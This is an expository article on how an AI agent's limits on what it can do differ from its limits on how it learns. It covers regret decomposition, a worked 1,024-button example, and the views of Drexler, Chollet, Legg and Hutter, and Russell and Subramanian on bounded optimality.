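# Limits on What an AI Agent Can Do and Limits on How It Can Learn

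## Two ways an agent can be limited

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations from an environment and chooses actions in it, such as a chess program or a robot that delivers coffee. An agent can fall short in two ways. It may be unable to do what a task requires, however much it knows about the task, or it may be able to do the task but not yet have learned what the task requires. For example, a delivery robot may have too little time to compute the best way around a person in a corridor, and a faster processor would help. The same robot may also steer badly for a week, until it has driven enough to learn which floors are slippery. Researchers have taken at least three views on whether these are two limits or one limit that appears in two ways, and the answer affects how people test agents and try to make them safe.

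In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) start from a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation, and the *history* is the record of all actions and observations so far. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation for every history and action. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every history. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) identify the agent with such a rule. These definitions allow the environment to be complex and to never restart.

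A learner is also a single policy under that definition, since the function already includes how the learner changes with experience. The definition therefore doesn't separate how an agent acts at a given moment from how it learns. A practical agent cannot store and reprocess an ever-growing history. The agent that Dong and colleagues design keeps a short summary of its situation and a table of estimated values, which it revises as it goes. At any moment it follows a simple policy of the form "in this situation, do that", and it moves from one simple policy to another as the table changes. An agent's *policy class* is the set of policies it can carry out, and learning, in this picture, is movement within that class.

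*Capability* is what an agent can do at a fixed moment, with the knowledge and resources it then has. *Learning ability* is how fast, how efficiently and over how wide a range the agent turns experience into new capability over time. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) separates generic capabilities (Jian can hit a home run) from specific ones (Jian can hit one on the next pitch), and treats the claim that GPT-4 can pass the bar exam as generic. A generic claim need not say when the action takes place, but if the agent is learning, the claim should say when the agent has the capability, because the agent may be able to do something in June that it could not do in March. The policy class sets the maximum capability an agent can reach, and learning ability determines how the agent progresses toward it.

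### Regret and its two parts

Both shortfalls reduce the agent's reward, so one quantity can reflect both. *Regret* is how much less reward an agent gets over a period than a stated best policy would. If $\lambda_\pi$ is the long-run average reward of a reference policy $\pi$, and $R_t$ is the reward the agent gets at step $t$, then the regret after $T$ steps is the expected sum of $\lambda_\pi - R_t$. The reference policy is chosen with full knowledge of the environment, which is why *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it the best policy in hindsight.

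Write $\lambda_*$ for the average reward of the best policy of all, and $\lambda_\Pi$ for that of the best policy in the agent's own class $\Pi$. Adding and subtracting $\lambda_\Pi$ at each step gives

$$\text{Regret}(T) = T\,(\lambda_* - \lambda_\Pi) \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\,[\lambda_\Pi - R_t].$$

The first term is the *approximation error*, the part of regret that arises because the best policy is outside the agent's policy class. The sum is the *estimation error*, the part that arises because the agent hasn't yet found the best policy in its class. Both names come from supervised learning, where the task is to fit a predictor to labelled examples. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), following Bottou and Bousquet, measures approximation error as the gap between the best possible predictor and the best one in the class, and estimation error as the gap between the best one in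 the class and the predictor the learner ends up with.

In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) also count optimization error, which remains when a training algorithm has not found the best fit to its data. A two-way split has to include this in estimation error, although more computing would reduce it and more data might not. So the two parts of regret do not correspond exactly to computation and experience.

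A predictor's approximation error is a single number, but an agent that keeps acting incurs the error $\lambda_* - \lambda_\Pi$ at every step. This gap does not depend on $t$, so the total loss grows at a constant rate as long as the agent runs. The per-step loss from the estimation term shrinks as the agent finds better policies, and it can reach zero.

Dong and colleagues prove that their agent's regret over $T$ steps is at most the sum of several learning terms, the fastest-growing of which is proportional to $T^{4/5}$, and one term proportional to $T$. The factor multiplying $T$ is what they call distortion, the largest difference in the best attainable value of an action between two histories that the agent's summary does not distinguish. Per step, the leading learning term is a constant times $T^{-1/5}$, so it shrinks slowly, falling tenfold each time experience grows 100,000-fold.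 The distortion term per step stays constant as experience grows.

This is the basic reason the two limits have different mathematics. The gap between the best policy in a class and the best policy overall can be defined without mentioning time or data. Work on *bounded optimality*, the property of being the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment, addresses a question of this type. Work on estimation error addresses how fast a sum grows with $T$, and the usual results assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers.

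### A game with 1,024 buttons

Suppose that one of 1,024 buttons gives an agent a reward of 1 each time the agent presses it, and the others give no reward. A random draw picks this button before the first step, and it never changes. The best policy in hindsight presses it at every step, so $\lambda_* = 1$.

Agent A knows the right button before the first step but can press only 512 of the buttons. Half the time the right button is one of these and A gets the full reward; otherwise it gets nothing. Its expected loss is 1/2 per step, so its expected regret after $T$ steps is $T/2$.

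Agent B can press every button but starts in ignorance. It does not see its own pay. All it receives is a hint of one bit after each step: number the buttons from 0 to 1,023 in binary, with ten digits each, and let each hint give the next digit of the right button's number. Before step $t$ agent B has had $t-1$ hints. These leave $2^{11-t}$ buttons in play, of which it presses one at random. It is therefore right with probability 1/1,024 at step 1, 1/512 at step 2 and so on, up to 1/2 at step 10 and certainty at step 11. Its expected regret over the first ten steps is

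$$\sum_{t=1}^{10}\left(1 - 2^{\,t-11}\right) = 10 - \left(\tfrac{1}{1024} + \tfrac{1}{512} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 10 - \tfrac{1023}{1024} \approx 9.001,$$

and later steps add nothing.

| Steps completed | Expected regret of A | Expected regret of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.970 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.001 |
| 18 | 9.0 | 9.001 |
| 19 | 9.5 | 9.001 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 9.001 |

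A is ahead in expected total payment through step 18, though by then only by 1/1,024. B matches A's capability much earlier, at step 10, when each has an even chance of the next payment. From step 11 B is certain to receive every payment, but it takes until step 19 to make up for what it lost while learning and overtake A.

A's policy class consists of the policies that press only its 512 buttons. A always earns as much as the best policy in this class, which is 1 at every step if the right button is among the 512 and nothing otherwise. Its estimation error is therefore zero, and its entire loss of $T/2$ is approximation error. B's class contains the policy "press this button forever" for every button, including the right one, so its approximation error is zero and its entire loss of 9.001 is estimation error.

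Agent C has both limits. It can reach only the 512 buttons whose first binary digit is 0, and it gets the same hints as B. Its approximation error is $T/2$, like A's. Its estimation error is exactly 9 if the right button is within reach and 0 otherwise, since no button in its class is then worth finding. The expected estimation error is thus 4.5, and the total after ten steps or more is $T/2 + 4.5$. Compared with B, the smaller class halves the expected estimation error but adds a loss that keeps growing with $T$. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* reports that predictors are commonly thought to show the same tradeoff, with a larger class tending to have a smaller approximation error and a larger estimation error.

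In the button game, each mistake B makes reduces its reward only on that step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a pair of environments where a mistake is permanent. In one, the first action leads to reward 0 forever and the second to reward 1 forever; in the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent that chooses wrongly can discover its mistake immediately but can't undo it. If a fair coin decides between the environments, the expected regret is $T/2$, the same curve as agent A's. Here, though, all of the regret is estimation error, because the agent's class contained the winning policy from the start.

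Estimation error can persist even where there is no trap. In a simulation by Dong and colleagues, an agent runs a service station where each customer pays a dollar on arrival. Fast service costs 50 cents a step; slow service is free but takes longer. The rate of new arrivals depends on the longest service time among the last dozen customers, so constant fast service would earn the maximum, 50 cents a step. Two baseline agents could have adopted this policy but stayed with slow service. One treated the arrival rate as fixed. The other experimented with a little fast service, but presumably too little to change the longest recent service time much. An agent that learned action values, with a bonus for actions it had seldom tried, eventually discovered that good service brings in customers. To tell whether a steady loss reflects a limit on what an agent can do, one therefore has to know which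 policies were in its policy class.

### Sample complexity

Regret adds up the reward an agent loses while it learns. *Sample complexity* is the number of examples or interactions the agent needs to learn to a stated accuracy. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a standard definition, which uses an accuracy $\varepsilon$ and a permitted probability of failure $\delta$. In every environment of a given collection, the learner must end with a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Its sample complexity is the expected number of interactions before it stops, in whichever of those environments makes that number largest.

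For agent B, with $\varepsilon$ below 1 and $\delta$ below one half, the answer is ten. Agent A needs no experience when it is compared with the best policy in its own class, but no amount is enough when it is compared with the best policy overall, because A can never press half of the buttons that could give the reward.

The number also depends on how much information each observation gives. If B sees its pay instead of hints, it can do no better than try the buttons one after another, missing 511.5 times on average before it finds the right one. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states a related general result that, for some policy classes, the sample complexity is at least on the order of the smallest of three numbers, divided by $\varepsilon^2$. The three numbers are the number of possible action sequences, the number of policies in the class, and the number of states times the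 number of actions. In the button game, which has one state and one decision, all three are 1,024.

Learning from little experience is different from using little memory or computation. *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) lists sample complexity (the amount of experience an algorithm needs) alongside space complexity (the memory it requires) and computational complexity (the operations it performs per step of experience). Algorithms with good bounds on the experience they need typically build a model of the environment and solve it for a near-optimal policy, which can take a lot of computation.

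### Computation, learning and permission

One standard textbook treats the two limits as separate dimensions. In *Agent Design Space*, a section of the book available at artint.info, David Poole and Alan Mackworth describe agents along ten dimensions, including planning horizon, representation and the number of other agents. In the computational limits dimension, an agent either ignores limits on time and memory or chooses the best action it can find within them. In the learning dimension, either the designer supplies the knowledge or the agent learns it from data and past experience. Poole and Mackworth add that the dimensions interact outside the simplest cases. They give a fair number of examples, but none pairs computational limits with learning. Their computational dimension also differs somewhat from a limit on capability, since agent A's trouble with the buttons has nothing to do with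 computing.

A third limit lies outside the agent, in the permissions and tools that people give it. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the word *affordances* for the resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world. It distinguishes a system's absolute capabilities, which are what it could do given any affordances, from its contextual capabilities, which are what it can do now with the affordances it has. A trained chatbot in cold storage keeps the absolute capability to converse but lacks the contextual one. Reachable capabilities fall between the two. For example, adding six-digit numbers is a reachable capability for a model that cannot do it alone but can browse the web to find a calculator. The paper treats absolute capabilities and affordances as independent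 of each other, and lists learning as a separate determinant of what a system ends up doing. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), draws much the same boundary, with capabilities among the factors intrinsic to a system and affordances and permissions among the extrinsic ones.

Suppose only a locked cover keeps agent A from pressing the other 512 buttons. If someone lifts the cover, A earns the full reward from the next step on, though A itself hasn't changed. While the cover is locked, A's regret is still $T/2$ if the reference policy can use every button, but zero if the cover restricts that policy too. The definition of capability therefore covers only the agent's own resources, mainly its memory and computing power, and not the actions people allow it.

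The three views of how capability and learning ability are related developed mostly independently. In the first, they are separate properties, and little can be inferred about one from the other. In the second, both limits follow from finite computation. In the third, acting and learning are opposite directions of a single flow of information between agent and environment. Proponents of these views come from several fields and seldom discuss one another's work, so readers have to reconstruct most of the disagreement. The views do have at least one connection. Abel and colleagues, who developed the information view, credit the idea of an agent as a function from histories to actions to Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, who in the 1990s worked out what it means for an agent to make the best use of a finite machine.

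## The view that competence and learning ability are separate properties

People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) takes this as a sign that the word covers two properties, learning capacity and competence. Competence here means roughly what a system can do now. The two properties are hard to tell apart in most people, who learn as they work, so Drexler imagines an expert in science or engineering who cannot form new long-term memories because of a drug or neurological defect. If this expert still produced brilliant solutions, people would consider the expert intelligent, even though the expert had stopped learning.

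In AI, developers make this separation as a matter of routine. Each released version of a system can be a fixed piece of software. In reinforcement learning, reward signals shape an agent's behaviour during training, but the trained agent can then do its job without receiving any reward. Drexler contrasts AI systems with people on four points:

| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Acting and learning | Happen together | Can be kept apart |
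| Where experience comes from | One person's life, one event after another | Many copies at once, with their records pooled |
| Whether experience leads to learning | Always, by nature | Only if developers want it to |
| How knowledge spreads | Through teaching and study | Through copying software |

Suppose a thousand delivery robots each drive for a day in a different building. Their manufacturer can pool the records, train one new version of the software on them, and copy it to every robot. Each robot can then cope with floors it has never driven on. It has become more capable through learning that took place outside it.

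Drexler uses the distinction to criticize two well-known definitions. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence similarly. Drexler objects that both definitions describe the competence of an accomplished adult and miss what makes a child intelligent. He also says that they conflate competence with learning ability, because people who picture a very competent machine tend to assume that it learns as it works. Those people may then conclude that such a machine must keep changing and could become unstable. This inference matters for his proposals on controlling AI.

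The charge is stronger against this assumption than against Good's wording. If learning is an intellectual activity, Good's machine must also learn better than any person, so his definition requires both properties. It does not follow that one running system must do both at once, and Drexler rejects that inference. In an earlier talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) calls learning and competence "dissociable components of intelligence".

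### Learning in the middle of a task

The expert who cannot form new memories can still hold a problem in mind, try an approach, see it fail and try another. The expert may be able to solve a problem that takes an afternoon, but probably couldn't complete a project that takes a year without very good notes to replace the missing memory. So the example separates performance from lasting learning, but not from learning within a task, which may be a large part of the work when the task is long or unfamiliar.

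*Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, a forum post, notes that most AI systems cannot update their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, after training. But a language model with frozen weights can write text that becomes part of the input for its later outputs, and the post describes this as a limited ability to learn. A fixed policy can include this kind of learning. Whether a deployed model has stopped learning therefore depends on whether one considers only its weights or also the text it is working from.

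Defenders of the separation can answer that a new problem does not always require learning. A commenter on the post describes a hunter-gatherer who can't climb a thorny tree and works out how to knock the fruit down with a long branch. The post's author replies that the person may already know enough about branches and loose objects to compute this solution without revising any belief about the world. That is a fair answer for the fruit, but it doesn't help with a task that depends on a fact the agent could not have known beforehand, such as which of 1,024 buttons gives a reward. The separation is therefore clearest when a task is short and the agent already has the knowledge it needs.

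### The ability to learn as a capability

A few pages after he separates the two properties, Drexler writes that the ability to learn is a capability. The two claims are compatible because of how he understands learning. In a person, learning to program changes the person's own brain, while programming a machine changes something outside it, so it is natural to treat these as different kinds of ability. In computing they can be the same kind of act, because developing a capability means building a system that has it, and the system that does the building need not change.

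A development system that produces a translation program has the capability to make translators, and it can do so without altering itself. The translator has the capability to translate but need not be able to learn anything. Drexler can therefore say both that learning is a capability and that competence at translation does not require it, but he gives up the idea that the two are different in kind. His separation concerns which system has each capability and whether having one requires having the other.

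*Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* reaches a similar position by considering how a single agent works internally. It describes learning as ordinary computation from observations to actions, except that the action is a change to the agent's own thinking. On this account, the boundary between competence and learning ability is somewhat ambiguous, since an agent could improve itself just by following a routine it already had.

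At the 2018 talk, someone asked Drexler whether a system that combined general learning with universal competence would be more useful than a system with only one of them. He answered that general learning algorithms are quite plausible, but that somebody must still decide what to train them to do. He sees organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of a tennis-playing robot as separate tasks with no obvious shared reward. This is a reason to doubt that general learning brings universal competence, but it doesn't show that developers would have no use for a system with a good deal of both.

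### Skill that developers can buy

While Drexler starts from how developers build systems, Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from how researchers test them. He argues that a high score at a task is weak evidence of a system's ability to learn, because developers can raise the score by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. IBM's engineers built knowledge of chess into Deep Blue, which beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing outside similar board games. OpenAI trained a system called Five on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2. Five beat top players, but within days of its public release, non-champion players found strategies that reliably beat it.

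An extreme case of skill without much learning ability is a table that stores situations with good actions and, for each new situation, returns the action for the closest stored one. Given unlimited examples, such a table can become highly skilled at any video game, although its ability to generalize stays fixed and very small. Inferring learning ability from skill is much safer with people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that would also help them learn other things. This inference depends on knowing how the player acquired the skill, and a machine can acquire it very differently.

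Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. His formal definition separates the learner, which he calls the intelligent system, from the *skill program* it produces for a task. This program is a frozen version of what the system can do at that task at a given moment. A training algorithm is an intelligent system in this sense, and the finished network that plays one game is a skill program.

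The measure uses *algorithmic complexity*. For a string or program $s$, $H(s)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $s$, and $H(s\mid x)$ is that length when $x$ is available for free. Let $S$ be the shortest skill program that reaches a chosen threshold of skill, $\theta_T$, in the evaluation of task $T$. Let $L_0$ be the learner before training, $L_t$ the learner at step $t$, and $d_t$ the data it receives at that step. In this simplified notation, *priors* are the share of the solution that the learner has from the start:

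$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S\mid L_0)}{H(S)}.$$

*Experience* is the relevant information that is new to the learner at each step, added up over training:

$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)}\sum_t \big[\,H(S\mid L_t) - H(S\mid L_t, d_t)\,\big].$$

Data adds to $E$ only if it is relevant and the learner has not already absorbed it. Repeated data therefore counts again if the learner failed to absorb it earlier, so slow learners accumulate more experience before reaching the same skill.

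*Generalization difficulty* measures how far the evaluation departs from the training. Let $R$ be the shortest program that would have performed best on the training situations. Then

$$G = \frac{H(S\mid R, L_0)}{H(S)}.$$

Chollet describes this as the share of the solution that $R$ and the initial learner explain, but the formula gives the share that they leave unexplained. He illustrates the idea with labelled points on a line. If $-0.75$ is false and $0.15$ is true, a very short rule that fits both is "true when $x$ is above zero". The rule fails on a later point, $-0.1$, which is true. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. The simplest rule that fits past data may therefore leave out information needed for later cases.

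The *scope* is the set of tasks that have some value and that the system can learn to the threshold. With $\omega_T$ for the value of a task and $p_C$ for the probability of a course of training $C$, the intelligence of the system is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T\,\in\,\text{scope}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{G}{P+E}\right],$$

where the inner sum runs only over courses of training that bring the system to the threshold. A learner that succeeds half the time therefore loses half the credit.

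### Equal skill, unequal efficiency

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long and two learners each start with 20 of those bits. Both take the same eight lessons, each of which contains a different 10 of the 80 missing bits and is shown twice in a row, for a total of 16 steps. The fast learner absorbs each lesson the first time and gets nothing new from the second showing. The slow learner writes to its memory only at every second step, so it loses each lesson the first time, and the same 10 bits are still new to it the second time. Both finish with all 100 bits and produce the same skill program.

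Suppose also that the shortest program fitted to the training situations, together with what the learners knew at the start, leaves 50 bits of the solution unexplained, and that the task's value and the skill threshold are both 1. A third system has the whole solution built in.

| System | Final skill | Priors $P$ | Experience $E$ | Difficulty $G$ | $G/(P+E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
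| Slow learner | 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Built-in solution | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three could not be distinguished by testing the finished programs. The third scores zero because a learner that already has the answer faces no generalization difficulty ($G$). If developers instead train on every situation in the evaluation, the program that fits the training also passes the evaluation, and $G$ is again zero.

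The button game also scores zero. The shortest program that would have earned the most in training presses the right button, which is also the solution, so agent B gets no credit for finding it in ten steps. Chollet's measure therefore covers only learning that must go beyond the training examples. This is narrower than learning ability in general, and a system could learn tasks like the button game quickly without scoring well.

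*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on Chollet's benchmark, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in cost efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. Chollet measures efficiency relative to priors and experience, not cost, so this figure does not rank the systems on his scale.

### Choosing tasks and counting priors

The average in Chollet's formula depends on which tasks are in the scope and how much each is valued. Chollet accepts this and calls the value of one scope over another entirely subjective. In his view, there is no absolute scale of intelligence, and researchers should use human abilities as their reference because they can only meaningfully assess human-relevant tasks. This reference makes the measure usable, but two researchers who value different tasks may still rank the same two systems in opposite orders, and the formula provides no way to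 choose between the rankings.

Counting priors is harder. Chollet concedes that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge would generally be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with sufficiently similar priors. He would count innate knowledge about objects or numbers, because it gives a head start on a task, but not innate strategies for learning, because they are the intelligence the test is meant to measure. He admits that this distinction is subjective, since knowledge helps with learning. The brain's machinery for navigating in two dimensions could be classed as either. The formula doesn't make the distinction, since $L_0$ includes the learner's procedure for updating itself along with everything it knows. If a good learning procedure shortens the path to a solution, the formula counts it against the learner as a prior.

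Comparisons of learning efficiency also depend on capability in another way. Chollet holds that one can't meaningfully compare the efficiency of systems that end at very different levels of skill, so a fair comparison fixes a threshold that all of them can reach, but the choice of threshold can change the result. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, describes one student who learns quickly up to 90% of the material and then slows down, and another who starts slowly but is faster after that point. If the first student takes 10 hours to reach 90% and 40 hours to reach 95%, while the second takes 20 and 25, the first is more efficient at the lower threshold and the second at the higher one. Chen concludes that Chollet's definition presupposes a constant rate of learning. Chollet's formula doesn't require one, since it only adds up experience until the learner reaches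 the threshold, but the resulting ranking applies only to that threshold.

These difficulties make it hard to express learning ability as a single number, but it is still distinct from skill. The three systems in the table differ however one counts their priors.

### One score for a whole lifetime

Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, make no such separation. They score an agent by the reward it earns in all environments that a computer could simulate:

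$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward over its whole interaction with environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$, which Chollet writes as $H$, is the length of the shortest program for that environment. An environment that takes one more bit to describe gets half the weight. The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity.

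$V$ mixes the two properties. Suppose an environment has ten questions, each worth 0.1. One agent has a built-in rule that gets six of them right, at scattered points, and never improves. Another gets the first four wrong, learns from them and gets the other six right. Both have a $V$ of 0.6. The second agent would be the better bet on an eleventh question, but one couldn't tell that from the scores. Adding more environments doesn't separate the two properties, because each adds another lifetime total in which early knowledge can make up for poor learning, or good learning for a lack of early knowledge.

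Legg and Hutter can reply that no agent could carry ready answers for so many environments, so an agent with a high total must also learn. This is plausible for very high scores but weaker for lower ones, because simple environments carry most of the weight and a designer may be able to prepare an agent for many of them. Their longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), describes intelligence as the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows. They say that whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult depends on the time scale. Solving a hard problem at once depends on experience, and solving it eventually may take only a long search through possible answers, so they place intelligence somewhere between the two. They also warn that when a tester can communicate a goal only through rewards, the test confounds solving the task with learning what the task is.

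*Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* concludes that Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", describes general competence rather than intelligence. The paper points out that an agent that loses its legs can achieve fewer goals, though it thinks as well as before.

### Which property the word should name

Psychologists have made a similar distinction for decades. *Universal Intelligence* describes how Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, a flexible ability to deal with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and abilities a person has built up. An adolescent may match an adult in fluid intelligence but have less crystallized intelligence.

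The papers of 2026 do not agree on one meaning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) keeps Chollet's idea but measures efficiency only by the number of actions an agent takes to solve an environment it has never seen. Actions are easy to count and allow comparison with people, but an agent may use fewer of them by computing for a long time between them, and the count does not show what the agent knew beforehand. *A Matter of Time* (2026) instead broadens Chollet's efficiency to include living things by also counting the energy, time and development required, and it credits an improvement only while the organism or system remains viable.

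Chen rejects defining intelligence as learning efficiency. Many studies find that children learn better than adults, so under this definition human intelligence would decline with age, which contradicts the ordinary use of the word. Chen also objects that "learning" means different things for people, who learn continuously from their surroundings, and for most AI agents, which learn in a training phase. The argument about children is a good one against defining intelligence as learning alone, but it doesn't count against the claim that learning ability is a real property, distinct from what adults are better at.

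Chen takes the criteria for a good definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap found that people used "probability" for two concepts, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, and that no broader concept covered both. Chen proposes a single definition of intelligence that combines the ability to predict with the ability to benefit from predictions, though one could instead say that "intelligence", like "probability", refers to separate concepts.

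Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, measures intelligence in two ways, as capability and as efficiency. Capability is the average chance of success over a range of environments. Efficiency is the gain in useful information divided by the energy the system dissipates in acquiring it. Information is useful if it is about whatever matters to the system's success. A trained system that no longer learns has an efficiency of zero, but Djordjevic insists that this doesn't mean it has zero intelligence, since it may still succeed in many environments.

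In a toy calculation, two agents match on some measurements and differ on others. In each of eight episodes, one bit of the observation determines the right action and another bit is irrelevant. One agent learns the rule, and the other memorizes all four combinations of the two bits. Both get every training case right and hold one useful bit. Djordjevic assigns 16 units of energy to the first and 24 to the second, so their efficiencies are 1/16 and 1/24. In a wider range of environments, the first succeeds every time and the second 54% of the time. The energy figures come from an assumed number of memory operations, not measurements of real hardware, so the example clarifies the definitions but isn't evidence about actual learners.

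Whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with broadly human-like abilities, depends partly on which meaning is chosen. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses several families of definitions to test the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on performance but not under those based on skill acquisition. It could not be judged under economic definitions without data on how far the systems replace human labour. Aguilera Briones selected and scored the definitions alone, and newer systems might do better on some of them. But higher scores on familiar tasks would not settle the disagreement by themselves, because judging how efficiently a system learns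 also requires knowing what its developers built in and how much experience it took.

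## The view that both limits come from finite computation

Any real agent needs time to compute an action, and the world can change while it does. The classical definition of rationality ignores this. Under that definition, a rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected value given its observations so far. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that no machine can meet this standard except in trivial environments. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take $10^{50}$ times too long and lose on the clock. They propose that designers look for the best program a given machine can run, instead of the best action. An agent's program also does its learning, so a limit on what the machine can run may explain both why the agent acts badly and why it learns badly.

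### The best program for a machine

In Russell and Subramanian's definitions, a *machine* is a fixed interpreter that runs an *agent program*. At each time step, the machine takes the program, its internal state and the latest observation, executes a limited number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action. The action can be to do nothing, for instance while the program is still computing. A program and a machine together produce a policy, and the policies that some program can produce on machine $M$ form the policy class of an agent built on $M$. This class is much smaller than the set of policies that a computer could work out eventually, because a program that needs more than one time step to choose an action must output something else in the meantime.

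Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of programs that $M$ can run, and let $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ be the expected value of running program $l$ on $M$, averaged over a set $\mathbf{E}$ of possible environments. A bounded-optimal program is then

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{l\,\in\,\mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

The designer does this maximizing, and the agent does not need to know anything about its own limits. An older proposal had the agent choose the most worthwhile computations before each decision, but that choice also takes time and can be harder than the decision itself.

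The definition doesn't mention learning, but a program often has to learn to satisfy it. In the game with 1,024 buttons, $\mathbf{E}$ contains one environment for each possible right button. On a machine with enough memory, the best program is agent B's. A program that ignored the hints would be right once in 1,024 steps on average.

### Three rules and an unknown deadline

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with an agent that has three decision rules. A slower rule recommends a better action.

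| Rule | Expected reward | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 0.2 | 2 seconds |
| $r_2$ | 0.5 | 5 seconds |
| $r_3$ | 0.7 | 7 seconds |

A program is a list of rules that the machine runs in order. When the deadline comes, the agent takes the action from the best rule it has finished running. If the deadline is known to be 8 seconds away, the best program runs only $r_3$ and earns 0.7.

Suppose instead that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds. Running $r_3$ alone now earns only $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, since the deadline falls after 7 seconds just 30% of the time. If the program runs $r_1$ and then $r_2$, it has the first answer after 2 seconds and the second after 7. It earns

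$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25,$$

and this is the most that any program can earn, although $r_2$ alone does equally well. The machine and the rules are the same in both cases, so the best program depends on the environment as well as on the hardware.

A program can also perform worse than its machine allows. In a simulated mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian gave the agent 40 neural networks for reading addresses, of which the slower ones were more accurate. At the best rate of about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

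Exact optimality is hard to prove for more complicated programs, and a small change of hardware can upset it. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, which allows a constant factor of extra speed. Let $V^*(l, M, n)$ be the lowest value that $l$ gets on $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be the same machine made $k$ times faster. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that

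$$V^*(l, kM, n) \;\ge\; V^*(l', M, n)$$

for every rival program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$. Such a program is basically sound and at worst needs a faster machine. A version of the definition allows extra memory instead of speed.

They also construct a program that has this property whatever the deadline is. It runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, in turn. With the three rules above, it runs nothing, then $r_1$, then $r_1$ again, then $r_3$. On a machine four times faster, it finishes $r_3$ after 2.75 seconds and earns about 0.55 under the uncertain deadline, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. The best program designed for the faster machine and this deadline would earn about 0.58, so in this case the designer loses little by not knowing when the deadline will come.

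### A learner outside the agent

So far the rules and their expected rewards have come from the designer. Russell and Subramanian next have an algorithm learn them from sample episodes. The algorithm learns one rule for each possible running time and estimates how much each rule earns, and a separate procedure arranges the rules into a program. Suppose each learned rule is within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule with that running time, and each estimate is within $\varepsilon_q$ of the truth. The finished program $l$ then satisfies

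$$V(l_{\text{opt}}, M, \mathbf{E}) - V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \;\le\; \varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_q.$$

The estimation term counts twice because the procedure may underrate the best sequence and overrate the one it picks. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and $\varepsilon_q$ is 0.01, the learned program earns at most 0.04 less than the best one. The guarantee holds with high probability, even if no rule in the language is correct.

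In this theorem the machine sets the maximum, $V(l_{\text{opt}}, M, \mathbf{E})$, and experience brings the agent closer to it, which is the same division as between approximation and estimation error. The theorem separates the two so cleanly because the learner does not run on the agent's machine. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge in their conclusion that "the learning algorithm was external to the agent".

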